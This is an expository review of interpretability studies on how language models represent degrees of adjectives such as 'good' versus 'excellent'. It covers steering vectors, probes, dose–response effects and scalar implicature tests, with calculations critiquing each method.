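The main measure of output on the template reviews also does not distinguish degrees. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Tigges and colleagues averaged the logits of "great", "amazing", "awesome", "good" and "perfect" and subtracted the average for five negative words. If an intervention raised the logit of "awesome" by 1 and lowered the logit of "good" by 1, the measure would not change.

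Their closest test of degree divided the positions along the direction into 20 equal ranges and used GPT-4 to label words from web text in each range as positive, neutral or negative. Positive words dominated one end and negative words the other, but neutral words filled a wide middle, with no gradual fade from strong to mild sentiment. "Excellent" may still lie beyond "good" at the positive end, but these three labels cannot show this.

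Tigges and colleagues also mention a direction for emotionally charged words of either polarity, which may be more useful for studying intensity. If *x* is that direction and *y* is the sentiment direction, then *x* + *y* represents positive sentiment and *x* − *y* negative sentiment. "Excellent" and "terrible" could have similar positions along *x*, above "good" and "bad". An experimenter could replace the position of "good" along *x* with that of "excellent" and see whether the model then treats "good" as stronger praise.

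### Structure beyond the shared direction

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a change in sentiment one direction captures. They used GPT-4o to describe 221 events, such as a changed restaurant booking, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. Each version came in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience, making 3,536 texts. For every event and style, they subtracted the bad outcome's activation from the good outcome's in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters.

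The average of these differences over new events was closely aligned with the direction from the training events (median cosine 0.953–0.975). But for a typical pair of texts, this shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference.

Both results can hold because averaging the differences keeps what they share and shrinks the rest, as it does for difference vectors from many scales. If a fifth of each difference's squared length lies along a common direction and the rest is unrelated from event to event, the cosine with that direction is 0.45 for one event but 0.94 for the average over the 33 events in the test set. So a high cosine between averages does not show that one direction captures most of the sentiment in a single text.

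Some of the remainder reflected style, because Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and audience of new texts better than with shuffled labels after removing the shared direction. They then removed up to three dimensions that distinguished either the tones or the audiences. Their measures of how distinct the styles were fell to 46–64% of the original values, while removing random dimensions had almost no effect. However, they changed stored activations and measured the result in those same activations, without running the rest of the model, so the test shows where information about style is concentrated but not that the model uses it.

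In their steering test, the researchers prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone while adding a vector for another tone at layer 20. They had first removed the vector's component along the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o then blindly compared the results with unsteered text and with text steered by random or wrong-tone vectors. In 92.8% of 608 comparisons, it judged the sentence steered with the target tone's vector to be closer to that tone. The outcome remained good or bad, as requested, in 150 of 152 sentences.

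The added vector was large, about 78% as long as the activation. Its length was 50 times the root mean square of the activation's entries. An activation with 4,096 entries, as in Llama models of this size, is √4096 = 64 times as long as that root mean square, so the ratio of the two lengths is 50/64.

Of these tests, steering from restrained to enthusiastic is the closest to moving from "good" to "excellent". It produced 128 wins, 29 ties and 3 losses, compared with 158 wins, no ties and 2 losses for steering from formal to casual. This result suggests that a model can make praise more emphatic without moving along the direction that separates good from bad. But more enthusiasm doesn't always mean a higher rating, since "It was good!" is more enthusiastic than "It was good" but no more favorable. Du and colleagues also used only one steering strength in the main test, so the results cannot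 show whether enthusiasm increases with steering strength.

### Turning a number up and down

The effect of steering on order is easier to check with numbers, because nobody disputes that 1957 is later than 1929. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) asked models for facts such as Karl Popper's birth year or a town's population. It studied six properties, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each, and recorded the activation of the name's last token.

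To find directions, they used partial least squares. Unlike principal component analysis, this method looks for directions in which activations vary together with the model's answers. For a single numerical answer, the first direction is

*w* = Σ (*x*(*i*) − average *x*) × (*y*(*i*) − average *y*),

shortened to length 1, where *x*(*i*) is the activation for person *i* and *y*(*i*) the year that the model gives. People with late birth years pull the direction towards their activations, and people with early ones push it away. The method then removes what this direction explains and repeats the search. Seven directions explained 91% of the variance in Llama 2 13B's answers about birth years, but the best result for elevation was only 43%.

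Heinzerling and Inui then added one direction at a time, multiplied by a coefficient, while the model answered. They call this patching, but it is steering as defined above because the new value doesn't come from a second input. They scaled the coefficients so that the largest in absolute value was 1 or −1. The table shows some answers for Popper, whose birth year the unedited model correctly gives as 1902, and for the German town of Zittau.

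| Coefficient | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Zittau's population, first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The rank correlations between coefficient and answer were 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98. The first direction predicted birth years best but was not the best for changing them, and at some negative coefficients it produced the year 1619. The population answers rose in order but jumped from a town's population to China's and then the world's. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may tend to output numbers that were common in its training text. A steering vector for merit could similarly make the model's answers jump from "good" to a common superlative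 and stay there.

The average rank correlation in Llama 2 13B, across 100 new people or places per property, was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

The edits also changed answers about other properties. Across the properties tested in Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7B version. Some side effects are reasonable, since a later birth usually means a later death. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses a general representation of small and large, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question, while the larger model also has directions for particular properties. Such a general representation would resemble a shared intensity direction. A similar test for adjectives could add a vector from "cold" to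 "freezing" and check whether "good" becomes stronger praise.

Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that editing one direction is probably too simple, because each property occupied several dimensions. A property's values may lie along a curve in those dimensions, as Modell found for release years.

### Steering strength as a dose

If a vector represents intensity, adding it to the model's activations with a small coefficient should make the model write "good", and a larger coefficient should make it write "excellent". But a vector that represents only polarity can seem to have the same effect.

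The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. Each possible next word has an output vector *u*, and its logit is *u* · *x*. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding *c* × *v* to the activation raises the word's logit by *c* × (*u* · *v*). A word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so steering multiplies the odds of "excellent" over "good" by

*e*^(*c* × (*u*(excellent) − *u*(good)) · *v*).

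Suppose the model would write "bad" with probability 0.5, "good" with 0.4 and "excellent" with 0.1. Suppose also that *u* · *v* is −1 for "bad" and 1 for "good" with both the polarity vector and the graded vector. For "excellent", it is 1 with the polarity vector and 2 with the graded vector.

| Vector and coefficient | bad | good | excellent | Odds of "excellent" over "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
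| No steering | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Polarity, 1 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Polarity, 2 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Graded, 1 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Graded, 2 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.85 |

The polarity vector doubles the frequency of "excellent", even though it has the same effect on "good", because it replaces criticism with praise, some of which is strong. A count of strong words or an average rating of the text would therefore rise with either vector, but the odds of "excellent" over "good" distinguish the two.

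This ambiguity affects the steering test by Tigges and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 small the start of a glowing film review and subtracted increasing multiples of the sentiment direction. GPT-4 labelled the completions positive, neutral or negative, and the share labelled negative rose gradually as the multiple increased. That share could rise gradually even if individual completions skipped mild criticism and went straight to severe criticism.

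Larger steering coefficients can also weaken the intended effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. They added each behaviour's steering vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Expression of the behaviour usually rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell sharply as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at the largest values. A few behaviours, mostly matters of format or style, benefited from stronger steering.

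The fall after the peak may happen because the text breaks down and gives a judge less of the trait to recognise, not because the model has gone past the top of a scale. The best coefficient also depended on how the vector was made. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples worked at higher coefficients, perhaps because they contained less noise. Across the 50 behaviours, the gap between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045). By analogy, "good" and "excellent" could be far apart in activation space without their difference making a good steering vector.

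Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, found no such fall on average. They steered three models towards eight emotions, and GPT-4o scored each response's emotional intensity from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Coefficient | Emotional intensity | Similarity in meaning to the unsteered response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.00 |
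| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 |

The scores for individual emotions changed less regularly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for disgust was 51 without steering, then 62, 54 and 63 as the steering coefficient increased.

The two studies' coefficients are not comparable because Yong and colleagues used vectors of length 1 at the last layer, while Bas and Novak used unscaled differences between averages at layer 15. A coefficient of 50 in one study could be a smaller change than 10 in the other, so Yong and colleagues may have stopped before the peak. Dividing the added vector's length by the activation's length would give a fairer scale.

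Yong and colleagues' method for making their vectors is also puzzling. For each emotion, they measured the change in activation from a neutral response to an emotional one in many situations. They then subtracted the average change for that emotion, which is the part all the situations share and what most researchers would use as the steering vector. After a further step to remove differences between situations, they took the main direction of variation in what remained as their final vector. As described, this procedure should discard most of the common signal, and it does not determine whether the vector points toward more emotion or less. The reported scores may well be right, but it is unclear what the vectors represent.

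### From calm to storm

Graded labels allow a better test because the experimenter can ask for a particular degree and check whether the text matches. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) did this for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a typhoon. An artist rated all 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort scale of wind force, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. The ratings covered style as well as events, so a tense conversation could get a higher rating than it would for weather alone.

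The researchers trained a ridge regression probe to predict the artist's ratings from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. On paragraphs left out of training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, compared with 0.01 for shuffled ratings. The steering vector was the average activation of 74 calm paragraphs (rated 2 or below) minus that of 117 stormy ones (rated 10 or above), so the 338 paragraphs in between did not contribute to it.

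They tried 224 combinations of layer and strength, and chose eight that gave reasonably coherent text at different levels of storminess. They then had the model continue the story, with a target level of storminess that rose and fell as it does in the novella. In static steering, they generated each passage with the setting that had come closest to the target level in earlier tests. In adaptive steering, they generated a version of each passage with all eight settings and kept the version whose probe score was closest to the target.

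| Method | Rank correlation of probe score with target | Passages that a judge called degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the target wind force | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The judge counted a passage as degenerate if it was incoherent, strayed from the story or began to sound like a chatbot. Even without steering, 50% of passages were degenerate, because the model was continuing its own increasingly strange text.

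The 0.96 is partly circular because the same probe selected and scored the passages. Wei and colleagues therefore had the artist rate shuffled passages without their context. His ratings had a rank correlation with the target of 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. He was not perfectly consistent, since his second ratings of 26 of Conrad's own paragraphs had a correlation of 0.74 with his original ones.

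Static steering gives better evidence about dose, because adaptive steering can succeed whenever one of eight attempts happens to work. The static steering result of 0.80 suggests that different settings produce different degrees of storminess. However, this is not a simple dose–response curve, because the settings varied in layer as well as strength and the score came from the probe.

Steering also turned calm passages into storms more easily than it turned storms into calm. One possible reason is that the probe can mistake broken prose for a storm. The researchers filtered for coherence because they expected this, and some of the stormiest writing is itself fragmentary. Text damaged by strong steering would then score as stormier, even when the steering was towards calm. The probe also sometimes scored text as calm when it had wandered away from the story. When the researchers rejected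 degenerate passages, the correlation for adaptive steering fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

### Where interventions mislead

Steering moves an activation in a straight line, which may take it off a curved representation. On the earlier curve, "good" is at (1, 1), "great" at (2, 4) and "excellent" at (3, 9). A readout of four times the first number minus the second gives 3 for "good", 4 for "great" and 3 for "excellent". The vector from "good" to "excellent" is (2, 8), and adding half of it to "good" gives (2, 5), where the readout is still 3. Adding any other multiple also leaves the readout at 3, because 4 × 2 − 8 = 0. If later layers relied on this readout, steering from "good" to "excellent" would never have the effect of "great", even though the model represents that degree. So when steering skips the middle of a scale, the cause may be the vector. Moving between the averages of neighbouring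 degrees, as Bhalla and colleagues did for temperature, would keep the activation closer to the curve.

Patching can also affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use for the property. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for "good" and 2 for "excellent", but it has no effect on later layers. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for both words. Patching "good" with the position of "excellent" along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 raises the position from 0 to √2, which adds (1, 1) to the activation. The second number is now 1, so the output changes.

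A method such as DAS could find this diagonal, because it searches for directions that change the output. Subtracting the activation of "good" from that of "excellent" would give the first number alone, and patching along that direction would not change the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit and produce unnatural activations, and they include simpler methods as a check. Those methods also reversed most predictions on the template reviews, so the sentiment direction is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. But on the Treebank phrases, DAS reversed about three times as many predictions as any other method, and it is less certain how much of that advantage comes from the model's normal use of sentiment.

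Automated judges pose a different problem because they rate whole responses, not the degree a word expresses. A response may get a higher score for joy because it contains stronger adjectives, more of the same mild ones, exclamation marks or an extra sentence about feelings. Using a second judge does not solve this. When Du and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 5, the target tone won 93.6% of comparisons instead of 92.8%, but both models received the same question about tone.

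A more direct test for lexical degree would fix an unfinished sentence, such as "The film was", and record the probability of every word on a half-scale at each coefficient. If the vector represents degree, raising the coefficient should first make "great" more likely relative to "good", then less likely relative to "excellent". As with rankings, the vector should be derived from words other than those tested. Some pairs should have a stronger word that is also the more common one, to rule out a vector that only favours rare words.

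## What a model infers when "good" is said instead of "excellent"

Someone who asks about a film and hears "It was good" may conclude that it was not excellent. A film described as "good" could still be excellent, but the listener reasons that a speaker who thought so would have said so. This inference is called a scalar implicature, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "It was good. In fact, it was excellent."

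People draw the inference from some words much more readily than from others. Linguists call this scalar diversity. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "likely" tends to suggest "not certain", while "good" seldom suggests "not excellent". They gathered 152 adjective items from three earlier studies, in which about 40 people answered questions such as whether "The problem is hard" means that the speaker thinks it is not unsolvable. At least half of the participants drew the inference for only 37 of the 152 items.

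### Why the right order is not enough

"Certain" outranks "likely" just as "excellent" outranks "good", so the order of the words cannot explain why people treat the two pairs differently. A listener also has to judge how often a speaker who could truthfully use the stronger word would choose the weaker one. By Bayes' rule,

P(excellent | "good") = P("good" | excellent) × P(excellent) / P("good").

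Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all films that are at least good are excellent, and that speakers always call a merely good film "good". If they call an excellent film "excellent" 90% of the time and "good" the other 10%, the probability that a film described as good is excellent falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. If they call it "excellent" only 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.30/0.80 = 0.38. The listener can then conclude much less, even though "excellent" is stronger than "good" in both cases. According to Lin and colleagues, the things a listener has to consider include politeness, how often the implicature occurs and the rest of the conversation.

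A model could therefore rank the words perfectly and still draw the inference too often, too rarely or from the wrong words. BERT may be an example. Its activations order adjectives well, but Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jeretic and colleagues in which a version of BERT treated scalar adjectives as synonyms regardless of their intensity. That version had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which may have changed how it used the order.

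### The prompt tests of 2024

Lin and colleagues tested both abilities through models' outputs. They tested the order by comparing the probabilities of phrases such as "good but not awesome" with those of the reversed phrases, using 34 templates. They could not read GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it about the phrases. They tested the implicatures by asking models the same yes-or-no questions people had answered, and counted "yes" as correct when at least half the participants had said yes.

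The implicatures were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for the "yes" items and one for the "no" items so that the more common answer doesn't dominate. A model that always answered "no" would be right on 76% of the items but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

| Model | Order, DEMELO | Order, CROWD | Order, WILKINSON | Implicatures, average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.452 | 0.567 | 0.623 | 0.464 |
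| GPT-4 | 0.666 | 0.739 | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.684 | 0.621 | 0.869 | 0.779 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.633 | 0.655 | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| Surprisal baseline | – | – | – | 0.709 |

Flan-T5 is a family of encoder-decoder models from Google, and the larger of the two models discussed here has 11 billion parameters. The baseline is a simple classifier whose only input is GPT-2's estimate of how surprising the stronger word, or a word like it, would be in place of the weaker one.

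GPT-4 was among the best at ordering words but scored slightly below this baseline on implicatures. It answered "no" to at least 90% of the questions, so it answered "yes" to at most 15 and missed at least 22 of the 37 implicatures that most people drew. When Lin and colleagues let it answer freely about "likely", it replied that the word suggests a high probability but doesn't explicitly rule out certainty. That is logically correct, and it requires representing "certain" as stronger than "likely". GPT-4 seems to have represented this order but treated the question as one about strict entailment.

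The comparison covers only four models, and because the two tasks used different sets of words, it cannot show whether a model drew better inferences from the pairs it ordered correctly. For the models other than GPT-4, Lin and colleagues reported the best result from several templates or scoring rules. With 152 items, the gap between 0.695 and 0.709 means little.

### Newer models

These models were from 2023. The largest study since then, *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It compared the answers each model gave after little or no reasoning with those it gave after much more. Some items used logical words such as "some", which usually suggests "not all", and others used scales of ordinary words such as "good" and "excellent".

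Reasoning made most of the open models take "some" or "or" more literally. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" in 38.8% of cases without reasoning and in 1.1% with it. The ordinary words behaved differently:

| Model | Inference from ordinary scales, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 8.8% |

In several closed or larger models, the rate for these scales rose further between the lowest and highest settings, by 7.5 percentage points in GPT-5, 15 in GPT-5.4, 21 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

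The Qwen3 results show directly that the activation for the weaker word does not by itself determine what the model infers. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3 only adds an empty reasoning block after the question. Because Qwen3 is a decoder, text added later cannot change the activation for "good" in the speaker's sentence. The model still draws different conclusions with reasoning on and off, whatever information that activation carries about the order of "good" and "excellent".

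A low rate is not necessarily a mistake, because people seldom draw the inference from most adjectives either. A model should be judged by whether it draws the inference from the same pairs as people do. Kou and colleagues planned to correlate the models' rates with human rates scale by scale, but did not run that analysis.

The wording of the question can also change the result. With a yes-or-no question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred "not all" and similar meanings more often as it reasoned more. When Kou and colleagues instead offered three choices (the second statement follows, may be true or false, or must be false), it did so less often. Much of the increase with the yes-or-no question came from a growing tendency to answer "yes", which also appeared when they removed the speaker's sentence. They ran these checks only on logical words, so this tendency may also explain the increases for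 ordinary scales.

Removing the speaker's sentence is a useful control because it tests whether a model's answer depends on that sentence. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B identified every "not all" implicature correctly without seeing the sentence that was supposed to imply it. A model could likewise answer that a film described as "good" was not excellent because most films aren't excellent, rather than because the speaker chose the word "good".

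Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of measuring whether a model infers "not excellent" from "good". Cho tested three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2 on 60 word pairs, including this one, with 100 sentences for each pair. One measure was whether the model gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent" as a continuation of "The movie is good". The other asked the model directly, in three different phrasings. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, so a model's result depended heavily on which measure Cho used.

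When Qwen2 had to choose between the two statements, it picked the implicature almost every time for every word pair in most versions of the test. This could mean that the model is insensitive to scalar diversity, or that it is biased toward answering "1", since the implicature was always option 1 in the prompts as described. The continuation measure is biased against the implicature, because the extra word "not" usually makes a sentence less probable.

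Cho also measured how steeply the rate of inference fell from the strongest pairs to the weakest, and found a clear slope for some models and prompts but not others. The steepest slopes were about −2.4. If these are percentage points per pair, the steepest possible slope for 60 pairs is −2.5, which a model reaches only if it always draws the inference for the first 30 pairs and never for the rest. A ranking based on people's answers would be unlikely to fit a model so closely, so Cho may have sorted the pairs by each model's own rates. If so, the slopes show that a model treats pairs differently, but not that it treats them the way people do.

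### Continuous Interpretive Steering

In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) looked for scalar diversity in the activations themselves. Cho collected 121 word pairs from four studies of human judgements and sorted them into five grades, from A for the strongest implicatures to E for the weakest. GPT-4o wrote 100 sets of three sentences for each pair: one with the weaker word ("Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun"), one with the stronger word ("All pets ...") and one that denied the stronger word ("Not all pets ...").

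The experiment used versions of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Cho joined each sentence's activations from several layers into one long vector. The same steering direction *v* was used for every pair, and it ran from the sentences with the stronger word to those that denied it. Cho then multiplied *v* by a coefficient *α* and added the result to *h*, the vector of the sentence with the weaker word.

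Cho counted the sentence as having the implicature if the result, *h*′, had a higher cosine similarity with the denial than with the stronger statement. In the uniform condition, *α* was the same for all pairs. In the graded condition, it was largest for grade A and smallest for grade E.

Both conditions made the implicature much more common by this measure. Cho then correlated the pairs' results before and after steering. The rank correlations were between −0.02 and 0.05 with uniform steering. With graded steering, they were 0.39 for Gemma 2, 0.38 for Llama 3 and OLMo, and 0.27 for Qwen2. Cho concludes that the models' activations encode graded sensitivity to implicature, and that steering can recover it.

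The results by grade point to a simpler explanation. These are the increases in the share of Llama 3 sentences that counted as having the implicature:

| Grade | Example | Uniform steering | Graded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | possible, certain | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | warm, hot | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| C | good, excellent | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| D | big, enormous | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| E | intelligent, brilliant | 0.94 | 0.00 |

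With equal coefficients, the weakest grade moved more than the strongest in all four models. The movement declined from A to E only when Cho made the coefficients decline in the same order.

A short calculation shows that the method would produce this pattern even if all the pairs were alike. Let *p* be the vector for the denial and *l* the vector for the stronger statement, and suppose they have equal length. Then *h*′ is closer to *p* whenever

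*h* · (*p* − *l*) + *α* × *v* · (*p* − *l*)

is above zero. Suppose the first term is −2 and *v* · (*p* − *l*) is 4 for every pair. With coefficients of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the five grades, the totals are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2. Grades A to C count as having the implicature and D and E do not, although nothing distinguishes the pairs except the coefficient. The total always rises with *α* as long as *v* points roughly from *l* to *p*, which is how Cho constructed it.

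The correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 do not support the conclusion, because they compare the steered results with the unsteered ones rather than with people's judgements. If every steering coefficient were zero, the correlation would be 1. Grade A moved equally far under graded and uniform steering, so graded steering apparently differed only in pushing the other four grades less, which preserves more of the original order. Uniform steering had moved nearly every pair close to the maximum, leaving little variation to correlate. Shuffling the grades among the pairs would show how much of the correlation depends on giving each pair its correct grade.

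The outcome measure is also only a distant proxy for inference. Cho changed copies of the activations and did not put them back into the model, so the model never answered anything, and Cho acknowledges that the measure may not reflect how people would interpret a model's response. The stronger statement also does not represent the literal reading of "some", because it asserts that all pets like the sun, while "some" taken literally leaves that open.

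The experiment does show that the step from asserting a strong word to denying it is similar across many scales. A single direction, estimated from only three sentence sets per pair, moved most sentences closer to the denial in four models. Negation is the obvious candidate for what this direction represents, since the denials typically contain "not" and the stronger statements lack it. Computing a direction from ordinary negated sentences, with no scalar words, would test this.

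### Linking the order to the inference

To test whether a model's stored order of words is connected to its inferences, a researcher could measure the gap between the words in each pair along an intensity direction derived from other scales, and compare it with the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked about the implicature. If larger gaps go with higher probabilities, the model may use degree to draw the inference. With 121 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 would be statistically significant, though pairs that share a word, such as "good"/"excellent" and "good"/"perfect", are not independent.

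Such a correlation would still need controls for word frequency and for whether the stronger word marks the end of a scale. In many of Cho's grade A pairs, the stronger word is one like "free", "always" or "impossible", which leaves no room for anything stronger, while grade E includes words like "brilliant" and "hideous". A model could track that difference without using how far apart the two words are in degree.

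An intervention would be better evidence. An experimenter could tell the model that Mary called a film good and ask whether she thinks it was not excellent. The experimenter would then shift the activation of "good" towards "excellent" along the intensity direction and record the odds of "yes" against "no". If the model uses degree to draw this inference, the shift should make "yes" less likely, and a shift towards "okay" should make it more likely. The effect should be larger than that of random shifts and should still appear when the question is reworded so that "no" expresses the implicature.

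Even then, the model might only be comparing two words. An implicature also depends on what the speaker knows. If Mary left after ten minutes, her saying "It was good so far" is weak evidence about whether the whole film was excellent. Kou and colleagues wrote similar scenarios for "some", in which the speaker had checked either all of the objects or only part of them. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B drew the inference only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 points at high effort. It is therefore a more promising model for testing whether an internal order of degree contributes to an inference about a speaker.
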